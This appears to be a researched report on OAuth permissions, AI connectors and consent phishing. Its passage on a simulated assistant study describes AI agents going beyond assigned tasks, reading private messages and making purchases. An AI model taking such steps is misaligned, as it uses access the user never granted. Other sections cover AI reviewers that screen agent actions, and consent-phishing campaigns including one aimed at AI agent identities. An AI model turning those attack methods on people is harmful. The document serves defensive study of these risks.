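The apps in the sample request between 1 and 32 permissions each. Because a security tool and a translation tool need different permissions, Longo and colleagues compared each app with others that do similar work. They used software to group the apps into 24 topics by the wording of their descriptions. The largest was file management, with 122 apps, and the smallest was AI legal assistants, with 12.

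Within each topic, the researchers ran three statistical methods for finding unusual apps. One draws a boundary around the typical apps, another compares each app with its nearest neighbours, and the third measures how easily random splits of the data separate an app from the rest. The researchers flagged an app only if all three methods identified it as unusual, which left 139 apps, or 13% of the sample.

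AI meeting assistants tend to request more permissions than the other AI apps in the comparison, and about 20% request more than ten. Almost 40% of AI translation apps request just one, usually to switch a participant's incoming audio on or off in a meeting. Others with similar functions request between 10 and 20. The gap suggests that some of these apps could work with fewer permissions, although apps with similar descriptions may have different features.

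An app can be anomalous without requesting too much access. Brochesia, which helps on-site workers solve technical problems through Teams, requests eight permissions that apply only to the team that installed it. The anomaly-detection methods flagged it because few apps use such narrow permissions. They also flagged TeamOrgChart, which draws organisation charts, because it requested too little access.

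The comparison can also miss excessive requests when most apps in a topic make them. HubSpot and Applauz describe their Teams apps as notification tools, yet both apps request permission to read Teams conversations. Neither stood out, because many notification apps request the same permission.

Longo and colleagues inspected eight flagged apps by hand and report that six had permissions that looked excessive, but their descriptions of the individual apps support this for only four. These include Vacation Tracker, which can change every calendar in the organisation, and Officely, a desk-booking tool that can delete any chat message there. Of the other four, Brochesia, TeamOrgChart and an AI assistant had narrow permissions, while the workflow builder Podio had broad permissions that suited its purpose.

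The researchers also had a language model, GPT-5.2, rate the most and least anomalous apps based on their descriptions and permissions. It rated most of the least anomalous apps as safe. It rated most of the most anomalous ones as risky but consistent with their descriptions, typically because a plausible permission covered the whole organisation. An administrator could reasonably use the anomaly score to decide which apps to review first, but it would be a mistake to approve or reject an app on the score alone.

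### What an attacker could do with the scopes

Security researchers have also studied what a malicious developer could do with the access that add-ons commonly request. Wan, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Is It Safe to Share Your Files?*, built several attacks on Google Workspace in their own test workspace. They then collected the scopes of all 4,732 add-ons in Google's Marketplace and counted how many had the permissions each attack requires.

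The researchers found that 3,504 add-ons (74%) could reveal details that Google hides from people who open a document through a general link, such as the email addresses of its other users, and that 3,184 (67%) could remove people from a shared file. They also found that 672 (14%) could make an outsider an editor of other add-on projects in the user's Drive, and so spread malicious code from one add-on to the next. Only 305 (6%) could send mail, but 92 of those could also view files, which would let them mail a private document to an attacker.

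Wan and colleagues' figures describe how much damage an add-on could do if its developer turned dishonest or lost control of it. That could happen after publication, because Google reviews an add-on at the start but does not require continued audits of its code, and users get no notice when only the code changes. The researchers did not look for malicious add-ons or judge what access each one needed, so they count a spreadsheet tool that has to edit spreadsheets as a risk even if it requests the minimum.

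Wan, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Scope*, tested whether Google enforces the limits on add-ons. Their tool ran 1,176 of the 4,523 functions that Google documents for add-on developers, using accounts with different roles on the same files. The researchers found 41 functions that let an add-on do something they thought it should not be able to do. None of the 41 let an add-on exceed its OAuth scopes.

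The failures were in the second check, which should limit an add-on to what its user is allowed to do. In one test, the owner of a spreadsheet hid a column of salaries and gave another person view-only access. That person could not unhide the column, but an add-on they installed could read its cells.

Wan and colleagues put 17 of the 41 functions in this group. They say another 21 let an add-on change who can use a file without the administrator's knowledge, which leaves 3 unexplained. Objecting to the 21 is partly a policy judgment, since the researchers want platforms to allow changes to sharing only when a person makes them by hand. They ran all their tests with their own add-on, so the results concern Google's controls and do not show that any published add-on exploits these gaps.

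### Connectors that change after approval

AI connector directories are newer than the add-on marketplaces and grew quickly in 2026. *Confused ChatGPT* (2026) lists 856 third-party connectors in ChatGPT's catalogue and 32 of OpenAI's own, 29 of which require OAuth. PromptArmor counted 1,014 published third-party connectors for ChatGPT in early May and 1,933 at the end of June. Claude's directory grew from 428 to 535 in the same period.

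PromptArmor also tracked existing connectors for six weeks, and 931 of 2,517 (37%) changed in some way, according to its *Claude and ChatGPT Connectors Change Every 9 Minutes*. PromptArmor sells monitoring and has an interest in making such changes look alarming. The 2,517 connectors slightly exceed the two directories' combined total at the end of June, so they probably include many that were added partway through the period and had less time to change.

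Far more of the changes involved tools than scopes. The last column of this table follows from how OAuth works; PromptArmor did not test it.

| Change | Number | New OAuth consent needed? |
|---|---|---|
| New tools in existing connectors | 1,686 | Only if the existing scopes don't cover them |
| Tool descriptions rewritten | 1,127 | No |
| Tools that changed the inputs they accept | 664 | No, unless the change requires a new scope |
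| Connectors that began giving the model instructions | 283 | No |
| New OAuth scopes requested | 86 | Normally yes |
| Read-only connectors that gained tools for writing | 21 | Only if the existing scopes don't allow writing |

A few connectors seem to account for most of the new scopes. Slack went from 1 scope to 34, Brex added 16 and Dropbox went from none to 8, which together make up 57 of the 86. When Dropbox listed no scopes, it already had three tools that could write, so the listings may not record all of a connector's access.

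PromptArmor says changes to connectors rarely come with a notice or a new request for consent, but it gives no count. New scopes normally do need fresh approval, because a refresh token cannot add them to a grant, though an administrator may approve them for everyone.

A connector can add tools without asking users for consent again if the scopes they have already granted cover those tools. Google Drive's connector gained 12 tools during the study, including tools for deleting, sharing and overwriting files. PromptArmor lists no new scopes alongside them, so the connector could offer them without new consent to users who had already granted full access to Drive. The same could be true of the 21 connectors that were once read-only, if their original scopes allowed writing. An organisation that checked only the tools when it approved such a connector would have granted more access than it reviewed.

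By the end of June, 46% of ChatGPT's connectors and 55% of Claude's had at least one tool that could write. ChatGPT's share had risen from 38% in mid-May, while Claude's had barely changed. OpenAI marked 2,415 of ChatGPT's roughly 20,200 tools as destructive, meaning they can delete or overwrite something.

Scopes also don't specify where data goes after a connector receives it. For *2 in 5 Claude Connectors Call External AI*, PromptArmor reviewed the tools in 487 Claude connectors and estimated that 189 had tools that very probably call a second AI service. For example, a search of meeting recordings through Zoom's connector may pass the query to one of Zoom's own AI suppliers. No scope lets a user allow the connector to read recordings but forbid that second transfer.

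Many MCP servers have no OAuth scopes to count. *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found 7,973 live servers using search engines for internet-connected systems. About 30% used OAuth, and 29% used fixed tokens or API keys, which have no standard consent step. The other 41% let anyone call their tools without signing in. Most of the open servers the researchers checked were tests or demonstrations, but one exposed more than 5,000 customer records. The researchers searched the internet at large, so the shares may be quite different in OpenAI's and Anthropic's directories.

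### Access that organisations have granted

The amount of access an app requests does not show how many users have granted it. Material Security's *The OAuth & Google Workspace Risk Report* counts grants in 20 organisations that use Google Workspace. Material Security sells tools for finding and removing such grants, so it too benefits if customers think they have a problem.

The median organisation had 1,760 grants and the largest had 14,337. Across all 20 organisations, 24.5% of grants included access that Google classes as restricted. Of all the grants, 4,335 gave full access to Gmail and 8,968 gave full access to Drive. The summary doesn't include the number of employees, so rates per person cannot be calculated.

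More than half of the grants (51.5%) had gone unused for at least 90 days. These included 1,526 with full access to Gmail, about a third of all full Gmail grants. Some may belong to tools that people need only once or twice a year, but others serve no purpose. The calendar assistant Clockwise shut down in March 2026, but Material Security found that it still had access to calendars and staff directories through dozens of accounts. Most providers end access only after six months without use, according to Li and colleagues.

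Material Security also reports that more than half of AI apps hold sensitive or restricted scopes. This figure cannot be compared with the 24.5%, which is a share of grants rather than apps and excludes sensitive scopes.

### Why the percentages differ

The studies count different things and use different tests for excessive access, so a higher percentage in one does not necessarily mean that its apps request more access than they need.

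| Study | Access counted | Point of comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Requested by 62 Google apps | What the app's description implies it needs | 50 request more |
| Harkous and colleagues | Requested by 100 Drive apps | The narrowest sufficient scope that Google offered | 64 request more |
| Longo and colleagues | Permissions of 1,069 Microsoft 365 apps | What similar apps request | 139 are unusual |
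| Wan and colleagues, 2024 | Requested by 4,732 Google add-ons | What an attack would require | 3,504 could expose hidden file details |
| Material Security | Granted in 20 organisations | Any use in the past 90 days | 51.5% unused |

Use is the hardest of these to measure from outside. Material Security can tell that a grant was active, but an app with full access to Gmail counts as active even if it reads only one message a month. Longo and colleagues left the use of permissions to future work. The three open-source apps in the OAuthHub study are the only ones here for which researchers could compare the requested access with both what the app needs and the code that uses that access. For a hosted AI assistant, the provider's logs could show which messages the assistant fetched, but judging whether it needed them would also require a record of what the user asked it to do.

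## What people understand when they approve access

More than half the grants in Material Security's sample had gone unused for 90 days. One likely reason is that people forget what they have approved. *Security and Privacy Perceptions of Third-Party Application Access for Google Accounts* (Balash, Wu and colleagues, 2021) compared what Google users remembered with the apps on their accounts. Its surveys predate AI connectors, but the approval process was much the same.

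### What Google users remembered

In the first survey, in spring 2021, 52% of 432 people recalled giving a third-party app access to their Google account. Of the 432 participants, 214 returned for a second survey and installed a browser extension that read Google's list of the apps with access to their account. The extension found at least one third-party app on 143 accounts (67%), and those accounts had six on average. Of the 95 returning participants who had not recalled granting such access or had been unsure, 52 had granted it.

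The researchers then asked participants about up to three of their own apps: the newest, the oldest and one chosen at random. A third of the people with apps were shown at least one they could not recall approving. About half were shown at least one they had not known could access their account data. Some had deleted an app from their phone and were surprised that it still had access.

Of the six most common permissions, participants worried most about letting apps see their "personal info", which many found vague. About 39% were at least moderately concerned about it. More than 70% were only slightly concerned, or not concerned at all, about each of the other five, even though these included changing calendars and deleting mail. Balash and colleagues suggest that people extend their trust in Google to the apps that connect to it. One participant thought an app must be fine because it had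 "partnered with Google". But only about a dozen answers expressed this idea, and a simpler explanation is that people who dislike giving apps access to their mail would mostly have refused it, and so would not have been asked about it.

Of the people who had any apps, 43% wanted to remove at least one after seeing them. The odds of wanting to remove an app were about one-sixth as high if the person had used it in the past month. About 80% said they rarely or never reviewed their apps, but 55% of all participants wanted a monthly reminder to do so, and 59% wanted to reapprove apps once a year. These are stated intentions, and the researchers acknowledge that people may have given the answers they thought were expected.

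About half (52%) of the people with apps wanted to change which parts of their account at least one app could access. At the time, Google's page only let them remove the app entirely.

### Narrower requests

Li and colleagues tested whether people would be more willing to approve a narrower request. Their OAuthHub software runs on the user's own device, collects data from Google and passes on only the part an app has asked for. They described three apps to each of 100 people in the United States. For each app, participants saw either Google's usual consent screen or an OAuthHub screen, chosen at random. For Uber, Google's screen requested permission to read all of the user's mail, while the OAuthHub screen requested only flight details taken from that mail.

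Participants picked which of four descriptions matched the data the app would get, then rated how likely they were to grant access. The researchers counted "somewhat unlikely" and "extremely unlikely" as denials. For Zoom, denials fell from 42.5% with Google's screen to 12.0% with OAuthHub's.

| Request | Understood Google's screen | Understood OAuthHub's screen | Reduction in denials |
|---|---|---|---|
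| Zoom, for Google Calendar | 97% | 97% | 72% |
| Uber, for Gmail | 94% | 87% | 56% |
| Notability, for Google Drive | 91% | 96% | 78% |

Better understanding does not explain why denials fell. Nearly everyone understood how much data the usual requests covered, and many objected to it. Fewer people understood Uber's narrower request than its usual one, with about one in eight misjudging what Uber would receive, yet denials still fell by more than half.

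The comprehension question was also fairly easy, because it covered only which data an app could reach and not what the app could do with it. A participant could answer correctly about Zoom without noticing that its usual request also includes permission to delete calendars.

The two screens differed in more than the amount of access. The OAuthHub version came with an explanation that the software would process data on the user's device and send the app only the results, and it offered a preview of those results. This reassurance may account for some of the extra willingness. Nobody connected a real account, so the experiment measured only what people said they would do.

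### Sharing data with an AI assistant

*Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports a study in which 203 people imagined training a future personal assistant. They decided which of their data it could share with various tools for tasks such as booking a trip. For each item, they could choose to always share it, share it this time, withhold it this time or never share it. A quarter of the questions included data that the task did not need, and every question carried a warning that some data might be unnecessary.

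Almost all participants (97%) shared something unnecessary at least once. They shared unnecessary items about 78% of the time when they wrongly believed the task needed them, and still did so about 38% of the time when they had correctly judged them unnecessary. Participants also withheld their social security number in about 46% of the cases where the task required it.

Wu and colleagues then built a model to make these decisions for the user. It combines a language model's prediction, based on the user's earlier choices, with the choices of similar people. It predicted 85.1% of decisions correctly, or 66.9% when it had no history from the user. Accuracy was 94.4% on its most confident predictions, but relying on those alone would leave the other decisions to the user.

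"Correctly" here means that the model's answer matched the participant's, so a perfect model of someone who shares too much would also share too much.

The model works because many people are consistent. About 85% of participants either allowed everything or refused everything for entertainment tasks, and the same was true for smart-home tasks. Only 32% to 44% did so for shopping, finance and travel. *PrivacySIM* (2026), which draws on the same data, emphasises that one person may share their location with one app but not another, and that few requests get the same answer from everybody. Both descriptions fit the results. A mailbox usually contains bank statements and travel bookings as well as newsletters, so a mail assistant would regularly handle the kinds of data for which people's choices are hardest to predict.

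### Rules set in advance

An assistant could ask users to set rules before it starts work instead of predicting their choices. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested this with 113 people from outside the software industry, who supervised a simulated assistant through a scripted day of 18 actions. Eleven actions were necessary for its assigned tasks, and seven went beyond them, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass.

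One group of participants approved or refused every action. For the second group, an AI model let eight actions through and referred the rest, including all seven that went too far, to the participant. The third group set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and accessing private information.

People who judged every action blocked about 60% of the overreach, compared with 54% with the AI reviewer and 40% with rules. The difference between judging every action and using rules remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, but the difference between the AI reviewer and rules did not.

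Participants set 114 of their 140 rules to "ask", which put off the decision until the assistant requested permission. When it did, they approved two-thirds of the actions that went too far. Every action involving private information was overreach, so a "never" rule for that category would have blocked all of it without interfering with the tasks. Yet 23 of the 35 people in this group chose "ask" for the category, and 17 of those 23 later let the assistant read their private messages.

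Not all of these approvals were mistakes. Yan counted anything outside the assigned tasks as overreach, including a call to the airport to confirm a flight, which nearly everybody approved. But participants in the rules group also went against their own earlier answers. During the day, they had to decide 56 times on an action they had said the assistant should never take, and they approved it 24 times.

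The rules cut the average number of prompts from 18 to 10.9, but they did not reliably save time when setup time was included. Participants in all three groups reported a strong sense of control, so a user's satisfaction with permission settings is poor evidence that the settings protect them. No real money or messages were at stake, and people might be more careful with their own.

### Repeated prompts and the 93% figure

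*Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) argues that users tend to approve broad increases in access so that they can get on with their work. As evidence, it cites Anthropic's figure that users approved 93% of its coding agent's permission prompts. The figure comes from a March 2026 engineering post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, which does not give the number of users, the period or the method.

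An approval rate alone is weak evidence of how carefully people read requests. When that post appeared, Claude Code by default asked before it ran a command or changed a file. Most of those requests were probably harmless, so a developer who studied each one might also have approved 93%. To tell careful approval from habit, someone has to slip in a harmful request and check whether people approve it.

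Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes such a test and reports a newer approval rate of 97%. A research vendor had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

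That decline fits approval fatigue, in which people stop paying attention to prompts after seeing many of them. But about five in six testers approved the dangerous command even early on, so fatigue can't be the whole explanation. The testers were not working on their own projects, which probably made them less careful. Anthropic was also making the case for auto mode, which has an AI model review the agent's actions in place of the user and which blocked 89% of the same commands. Auto mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on Pro, Max and Team plans in August 2026, and in October Anthropic announced the same change for most Claude apps on those plans.

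People evidently don't approve everything by reflex. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents, compared with 3% of prompts for single actions, though they may reject a plan because they prefer another approach rather than because they see a danger.

Many users also avoid prompts by granting more access. Anthropic found that 62% had turned prompts off at some point or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions started with prompts off.

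Even professionals are unsure what they are approving. For *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115. The practitioners mostly understood agents through results they could inspect, and knew less about how the agents used data behind the scenes. How closely they checked a request depended partly on trust and time pressure. Salerno and colleagues advise designers not to treat repeated approvals as a lasting preference. The same advice applies to predicting a user's decisions, since a model trained on a tired user's clicks would learn to approve requests.

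### All or nothing, or too many choices

Coarse scopes force people to accept everything an app requests or not use the app. Finer scopes let them refuse access the app doesn't need, but can give them more to read and decide. Parkinson and colleagues describe the same trade-off for agents, where broad permissions leave unneeded access in place and narrow ones lead to more approval requests.

In the user studies, many of the Google users wanted to reduce an app's access but could not. 53% also wanted apps to ask permission every time they used the account, but the Claude Code test suggests that such prompts would soon give users very little protection.

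The OAuthHub experiment suggests a way to narrow an app's access without asking users to make more decisions. Each participant still made one decision per app, because the request had already been narrowed before it reached them. Finer scopes add to the user's choices only if the user has to select them. A developer can select them instead, if the provider offers a suitable scope, and so can an administrator.

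For the mail task on Microsoft 365, leaving out `Mail.Send` rules out sending from the start, like a "never" rule in Yan's study. If the assistant can request `Mail.Send` later, the rule becomes "ask", and many people would probably say yes.

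## Attacks that trick users into approving an app

In consent phishing, an attacker registers an app with Google, Microsoft or another provider, then uses a false story to get someone to approve it on the provider's real consent screen. The app then has the same kind of access grant as a legitimate app, and the attacker can read, copy or send whatever its scopes allow.

### Why passwords and second factors don't stop it

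Ordinary phishing uses a fake sign-in page to collect a password. Many organisations defend against this with multi-factor authentication, which requires further proof of identity, such as a code from the user's phone, so a stolen password is not enough to sign in. In consent phishing, the victim signs in on the real page and completes this extra step too. When the victim clicks "Allow", the provider issues tokens to the attacker's app.

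Multi-factor authentication doesn't help against these attacks because it checks who is signing in, not whether the app is trustworthy, and the app's later requests need no sign-in. The common advice to check the web address doesn't help either, because the consent screen really does belong to Google or Microsoft.

### The fake Google Docs app

On 3 May 2017, Google users reported emails in which someone, often a person they knew, seemed to be sharing a document. Zdrnja (2017), in *OAUTH phishing against Google Docs*, traced the link that day to Google's own authorization page. The page asked users to approve an app supposedly needed to open the document. If they approved it, the app sent the same email to everyone in their contact list.

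Google's *Protecting you against phishing* mentions only contact information when describing the access users gave the app. The app could probably also send mail from their accounts, since the emails appeared to come from those users. Users could approve the app without an administrator, even in organisations that paid for Google's office suite.

Google stopped the campaign within an hour and revoked all the access the attacker had gained. It said fewer than 0.1% of its users were affected. Tom's Hardware converted this to a million people, which is better read as an upper limit.

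That July, Google added a warning screen for new, unverified web apps. According to Nexus Decode's *Google bolsters security to prevent another Google Docs phishing attack* (2017), Google also planned to show such warnings for Apps Script and to put some existing apps through verification. The warning made it harder for a newly registered app to pass as an established one, but users still decided whether to approve it.

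### Microsoft's court case

In December 2019, Microsoft's Digital Crimes Unit found a group sending emails with links to what looked like business documents, such as a fourth-quarter report. The links led to a request to approve a malicious app. Microsoft disabled the app, but the group returned in 2020 with new apps and emails about a "COVID-19 Bonus".

An employee who approved one of these apps gave the group access to their email, contacts and notes, and to files in OneDrive and SharePoint. Microsoft says the group often targeted business leaders and tried to redirect wire transfers. A criminal who can read a company's emails about an invoice can write a convincing request to send the payment to a different account.

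The campaign reached customers in 62 countries. Microsoft alleged in its legal complaint that the group had emailed millions of Office 365 users in a single week, according to CRN's *Microsoft Seizes Domains Used For COVID-19-Themed Phishing*. Probably far fewer users approved an app.

Because the group could keep registering new apps, Microsoft sought control of its web domains. Law360's *Microsoft Sues To Block 'COVID-19 Themed' Phishing Scheme* reports that on 1 July 2020 a US federal judge gave domain registries five business days to hand over the domains. An app needs a web address to receive its authorization codes, so losing the domains could disable several apps at once.

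Microsoft's first advice to the public was to turn on two-factor authentication. This helps protect against stolen passwords, but it would not have stopped anyone from approving these apps.

### Verified publishers who weren't

Microsoft marks some apps on the consent screen with a blue badge to show that the publisher has confirmed its identity through a Microsoft partner account. In late 2022, attackers got the badge by impersonating real companies when they enrolled in the partner programme.

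*The Dangerous Consequences of Threat Actors Abusing Microsoft’s “Verified Publisher” Status*, by Proofpoint, which sells email and cloud security, describes three such apps. Proofpoint found that each showed a publisher name very similar to a real company's and linked to that company's terms of service on its consent screen. Two of the apps received their badge one day after the attackers created them.

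Two of the apps were called "Single Sign On (SSO)" and the third was called "Meeting", and they used an old version of Zoom's icon. All three asked to read the user's mail and mailbox settings and to keep their access over time. One also asked to send mail and to read calendars and online meetings. Individual users could approve all of these permissions, and those who did included finance and marketing staff, managers and executives.

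Microsoft (2023) says the attackers used the apps mainly to steal email, and that the affected customers were mostly in the UK and Ireland. Neither Microsoft nor Proofpoint says how many customers were affected. Proofpoint first saw the campaign on 6 December and says it ended on 27 December, so the apps were in use for about three weeks, compared with an hour for the fake Google Docs app. A smaller, targeted campaign is harder to spot than one that emails itself to every victim's contacts.

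Microsoft disabled the apps in every tenant, notified the customers and tightened its vetting of partners. The disabled apps could reach data only until their last access tokens expired, usually within 60 to 90 minutes.

Even a perfect identity check would not show users what an app does with its access, because the badge confirms only who published it. Proofpoint had already described attackers taking over the accounts of verified publishers. Redmond Magazine's *Consent Phishing Attack Passed Microsoft Verified Publisher Checks* (2023) reports that Proofpoint had been saying since at least May 2021 that the badge gave too little assurance.

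Verification still makes more work for attackers, and Proofpoint continued to recommend it. The company advised letting users approve an app only if it has a verified publisher and asks for low-risk permissions. The second condition would have mattered more here, since the apps met the first one and permission to read someone's entire mailbox is not low-risk.

### The Data Loader phone calls

Companies use Salesforce's software to keep their customer records. Other apps connect to it through OAuth, much as they do to an office suite. Since October 2024, a criminal group that investigators call UNC6040 has phoned companies' call centres while posing as IT support, according to the FBI's *Cyber Criminal Groups UNC6040 and UNC6395 Compromising Salesforce Instances for Data Theft* (2025).

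The caller claimed to be closing a support ticket and guided the employee to Salesforce's real page for connecting apps. There the employee approved an app controlled by the attackers, often a modified copy of Data Loader, Salesforce's tool for importing and exporting data in bulk. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Cost of a Call* (2025) reports that the attackers sometimes named the app "My Ticket Portal" to match the caller's story.

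The app let the group search a company's Salesforce records and copy entire tables. Some victims received calls or emails, sometimes months after the theft, demanding payment in bitcoin within 72 hours.

Only an administrator or another user with enough privileges could approve the app. The callers got customer-support employees to approve it, so some companies had evidently given those privileges to people who did not need them. Google Threat Intelligence Group recommends letting only a few trusted administrators connect new apps.

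The losses can't all be attributed to consent screens, because the campaign also used conventional phishing. In some calls, the attackers asked for passwords and multi-factor codes, then signed in and added Data Loader themselves. They also used stolen passwords to get into victims' accounts on other services, including Microsoft 365.

As of June 2025, Google had linked the campaign to about 20 organisations, only some of which had lost data, according to Particle.news' *Voice phishing campaign uses fake Salesforce Data Loader*. SC Media's *ShinyHunters group exploits OAuth trust, prompting Microsoft security upgrades* (2026) reports up to 700 victims, but that figure appears to include companies whose data the attackers reached with tokens stolen from legitimate vendors.

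Google itself was among the victims. In June 2025, the attackers copied contact details and notes about small and medium businesses from one of its Salesforce databases before Google cut off their access. Google says the data was basic and largely public.

Salesforce responded that September by blocking most users from any connected app that their organisation had not installed. Salesforce's *Get ready for changes to connected app usage restrictions* (2025) describes an exception for people who had already approved an app, unless the app connects through the "device flow", in which the user types in a short code. The Data Loader callers had used such a code. Salesforce Ben, a news site for Salesforce users, reports that administrators and developers can still receive permission to test apps before installing them.

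After the change, most of the people the callers were likely to reach could no longer decide whether to approve an app. Attackers have also used codes against Microsoft 365 users. ITPro's *Warning issued as surge in OAuth device code phishing* reports a surge in account takeovers that begin when the victim types a code into Microsoft's real sign-in page.

### The attacks on prominent people

The FBI's notice of 1 September 2026 concerns personal accounts. Since late 2025, attackers have been messaging prominent people, their relatives and their acquaintances. In recent cases, they posed on a commercial messaging app as government officials, journalists or other public figures and sent a link that supposedly led to a shared file. In earlier cases, they posed as event planners who needed to verify a guest's identity.

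The link leads to a real consent screen. According to the FBI, the attackers' apps request extensive permissions, including reading and sending email and reading and writing files. The owner of a personal account can approve these permissions alone. Relatives and friends of the main target are useful to attackers because their mailboxes may hold years of correspondence with that person.

The FBI does not say how many victims there were or report any new countermeasure by Google or Microsoft. *FBI raises alarm over deceptive phishing campaign targeting prominent people* (Kapko, 2026) notes that officials did not describe the attackers' origins or aims. The FBI advises people to confirm a sender's identity separately and approve only apps they trust.

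Microsoft's recent rules requiring an administrator's approval offer little help here, because personal accounts have no administrator. Google's warning about unverified apps covers personal accounts, but the FBI does not say whether victims saw such a warning and continued, or whether the apps had passed a review. Knowing which happened would make it much easier to judge how well verification works nine years after the fake Google Docs app.

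### BluePhishing and AI agents

BluePhishing applies consent phishing to Entra Agent ID, Microsoft's identity system for AI agents. Proofpoint's researchers demonstrated the technique and published it in November 2026 after warning Microsoft. No one has reported its use in a real attack. Proofpoint's *BluePhishing* (2026) argues that Entra Agent ID closely follows Microsoft's older model for apps and has inherited many of its opportunities for abuse.

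Entra creates agents from a blueprint, a template that sets their permissions. One blueprint can produce many agents, each with its own identity. In the demonstration, the attacker prepares a blueprint in their own tenant and sends someone in another organisation a link to Microsoft's real consent screen. An administrator can approve the blueprint for the whole organisation, while an ordinary employee can grant only the access they already have.

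Approval also gives the blueprint permission to create agents in the victim's tenant, which an ordinary app would not get. Entra grants this permission automatically, according to *250 агентов в облаке, и все с чужими правами*, a Russian news report on the research (Antipov, 2026). Proofpoint found that one approval could lead to as many as 250 agent identities. An organisation can control the original consent, but it cannot remove only the blueprint's permission to create agents.

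The new agents can inherit permissions from the blueprint. Proofpoint used inherited permissions to read information about the organisation's users and groups through Microsoft Graph. According to Microsoft's documentation, administrators can see which permissions a blueprint needs when they review it. But in Proofpoint's tests, the user permissions that agents inherited did not appear in Entra or Graph, so an administrator investigating an agent later might not be able to tell what it could do.

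The 250 identities are probably less dangerous than they sound. Creating more agents with the same permissions doesn't by itself expose more data, though it gives defenders more to find and remove. Microsoft's block on high-risk permissions for agents also limits the damage. Red Canary, a security company, points out that an agent acting for a user is subject to the usual limits of delegated access.

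A more serious problem is that the attacker keeps control of the blueprint. Datadog's *Entra Agent ID* (2026) explains that anyone who can add a credential to a blueprint can use all the agents made from it, in every tenant. Agents have inherited this weakness, among others, from ordinary third-party apps used by many organisations.

Proofpoint advises organisations to restrict consent for outside blueprints, check the permissions they request and watch the logs for new agents. Antipov reports no fix from Microsoft, but says the company planned to let ordinary users create blueprints by default from November 2026, which could give attackers more accounts to work from.

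Attackers can also use an AI agent as bait. Datadog (2025) showed that an attacker could build an agent in Copilot Studio, a Microsoft tool for making chatbots, and put a consent-phishing link behind its "Login" button. The agent could then send the victim's token to the attacker. This was also a demonstration by researchers, and Microsoft promised to address the problem in future product updates.

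### What finer scopes would have changed

Finer scopes restrict honest developers more than attackers, because an attacker chooses what to request. Two of the three apps with false badges requested `Mail.Read`, the permission a genuine mail summariser would need, and did not request permission to send mail. If Microsoft had also offered a permission for one folder or one correspondent, the attackers would not have used it.

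A narrow scope limits the damage if the attacker cannot get a broader one. Someone asked to review a draft could be tricked into approving an app that has only `drive.file`, Google's per-file scope, and the attacker would see almost nothing. Offering a narrow scope does little, however, unless the provider also makes broad scopes hard to get.

Microsoft's current defaults require an administrator to approve apps that read mail, so all three of the 2022 apps would now need that approval in an organisation that uses the defaults. The defaults still don't require it for `Mail.Send`, and an app with that permission alone could send a phishing email to a list of colleagues from a trusted address.

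Narrower requests might even make deception easier. In the OAuthHub experiment, people denied requests less often when apps asked for less data. A malicious app that asked for less could also win more approvals, though each approval would expose less. This is only a guess about how people would treat an unfamiliar app, because the experiment used well-known companies.

A narrower scope would be hard to define for Data Loader because the real tool exists to move large amounts of data, so a limit on volume would fit better. Google Threat Intelligence Group recommends a Salesforce feature that can raise an alert about unusually large downloads or block them. In one of the thefts the group investigated, the attacker had copied only about 10% of the data when the victim noticed and revoked the access.

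Okta's *Why attackers keep winning with consent phishing* argues for another approach, in which security administrators approve connections between apps in advance so that users see fewer consent prompts. Okta sells the kind of identity software that would manage these approvals, but the argument fits the cases, most of which relied on one employee making a quick decision.

Attackers can fool administrators too. Paubox reports that Katie Knowles of Datadog, commenting on the Copilot Studio attack, warned that Microsoft's tighter rules for ordinary users would not protect administrators. Moving the decision to administrators leaves fewer people to deceive, but each mistake can do more damage if it gives an app access to the whole organisation.

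### What the cases leave unknown

None of these reports shows how common consent phishing is. They cover attacks that someone discovered and chose to publish, and a quiet theft of email may never be discovered. Discovery can also take months, as it did for the Salesforce customers who learned of the theft from an extortion demand. Much of the public detail comes from companies that sell protection against these attacks and tend to write about the most striking ones.

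The reports contain even less information about failed attacks. Millions of people received the emails in the 2020 case, but there is no count of how many clicked the link, read the consent screen and refused. Google's 0.1% is a share of all its users, most of whom presumably never received the fake invitation, so it does not measure how persuasive the invitation was.

This makes it hard to judge the countermeasures. Attackers moved from an app that anyone could register to apps with false badges, and then to phone calls. Each defence may have worked well enough to force a change, or different criminals may have preferred different methods. Google and Microsoft could narrow this down by checking their records of apps they later disabled and counting how often people who reached the consent screen approved the app.

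## Breaches through apps that were approved in good faith

An organisation can lose data through a legitimate app even if it blocks every deceptive one. The developer may use its access in ways that users didn't expect, or attackers may break into the developer's systems and steal its customers' tokens. Unlike the Data Loader callers, these attackers don't have to trick anyone at a consent screen.

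### Facebook's friends permission

Until 2015, Facebook let apps request data about a user's friends as well as the user. Aleksandr Kogan, a psychologist at Cambridge University, used this permission in 2014 for a personality quiz that about 270,000 people installed. The app also collected details such as likes and location from their friends' profiles. Kogan broke Facebook's rules by passing data to Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm. Facebook estimated in April 2018 that the data might cover up to 87 million people, or about 320 for each person who installed the quiz.

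The friends had not approved the access themselves, but Facebook treated the installer's approval as enough unless a friend had changed a separate privacy setting. Workspace accounts raise a similar problem because a mailbox contains many messages that other people wrote.

A permission limited to the installer's own profile would have blocked Kogan's access to nearly all of the 87 million profiles. It would not have stopped him from passing on the profiles of the 270,000 installers, because scopes don't control where data goes after an app receives it. Facebook announced in April 2014 that it would remove the friends permission, but it gave existing apps, including Kogan's quiz, a year to adjust.

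### Pokémon Go's full access

In July 2016, the security researcher Adam Reeve noticed that Pokémon Go, a mobile game released a few days earlier, had "full access" to his Google account. He had signed in with Google on an iPhone and had seen no screen asking him to approve this. According to Google's help page, an app with full access could see and change nearly everything in an account.

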